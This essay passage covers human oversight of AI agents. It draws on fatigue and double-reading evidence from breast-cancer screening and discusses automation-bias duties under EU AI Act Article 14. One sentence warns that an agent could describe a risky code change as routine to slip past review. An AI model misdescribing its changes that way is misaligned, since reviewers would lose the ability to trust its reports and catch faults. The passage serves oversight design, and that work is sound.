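Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, which suggests that reviewers need frequent breaks. The best evidence from real inspection work is more reassuring. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 360 experts who read breast X-rays from 1,069,566 women in England. Cancer detection did not fall over 200 consecutive cases. The experts sped up from about 74 seconds a case to 55, and they called back fewer women for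 more tests (3.24%, down from 4.66%), mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of this question in real workplaces. Radar operators in the Second World War detected less after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later radar study and an airport study found no decline. In a Norwegian screening programme, detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, though harder or riskier cases may have been unevenly spread across the sessions.

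The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, and they knew that a missed cancer could kill someone. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work that the requests kept interrupting. An engineer told to review twenty changes by evening may be more like the testers. Little evidence supports a fixed rule about breaks. It would make more sense to spread the seeded faults through the working day, see whether detection falls in the afternoon, and let engineers set their own pace.

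The English programme also has two specialists examine each woman's X-rays separately. If they disagree, a third reader or a group usually decides, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. If two engineers each missed 40% of faults and their mistakes were independent, 16% of faults would get past both. To keep their mistakes independent, the second engineer should work from the code alone. Laboratory evidence on double reading is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double screening, so inserting them is a poor reason to drop the second reader.

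Nobody could run the whole procedure on every change. If three of the engineer's twenty changes touch logins, payments or permissions, opposing cases for those three would take about half an hour. Software should pick the risky changes based on which files they alter, because an agent could describe a risky change as routine.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers be kept aware of automation bias, partly overlaps with this process. According to the text published by the European Commission, overseers of high-risk systems must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The login agent would probably fall outside these rules. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

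As of early December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 14. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites as one reason the late arrival of technical standards meant to explain how providers could comply.

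Lawyers disagree about whether providers can satisfy Article 14 just by making people aware of automation bias. On a literal reading, a clear notice is arguably enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which rules out measures that don't work. They concede that the weak wording may reflect uncertainty about what reduces automation bias, and warn that a fixed list of remedies could miss what matters in a particular workplace. They propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, which providers would have to keep up with.

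Experiments on AI output suggest that knowing about a bias may not help people resist it. Briefing people about manipulative tactics made no significant difference in the *AI Watchdog* experiment, and DeepMind's fact-checkers followed wrong verdicts despite several on-screen warnings. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The paper concludes that Article 14 anticipates this failure but cannot prevent it. The figure is good evidence that automation bias is common, but it would be evidence against awareness as a remedy only if the clinicians had learned about the bias beforehand.

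Some readers of the Act already assume it requires more than a notice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the automation bias clause into questions for companies that use AI in hiring, including whether the system releases information progressively, whether it offers alternatives instead of a single answer, and whether more than one person oversees each case. The Act itself requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

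The duty also falls on only one of the parties that should bear it. Article 14 addresses providers, who control the screen the overseer looks at, but employers control the workload, the deadlines and the training. Article 26 requires employers to give overseers the necessary training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this gives employers a matching duty, but the article doesn't mention automation bias. The 2026 amendment also softened organisations' general duty from ensuring that staff understand AI to taking measures to support that understanding.

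Enforcement may be harder than interpretation, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad approval doesn't show that the overseer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the records for signs of bias, such as approvals that came too quickly. They say the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for bias, but they doubt that lawmakers will demand anything so expensive. Seeded cases are one way to run that test. A regulator who asks for the results should also ask how often overseers reject sound cases, since a provider could otherwise pass a test for automation bias by making its overseers distrust everything.
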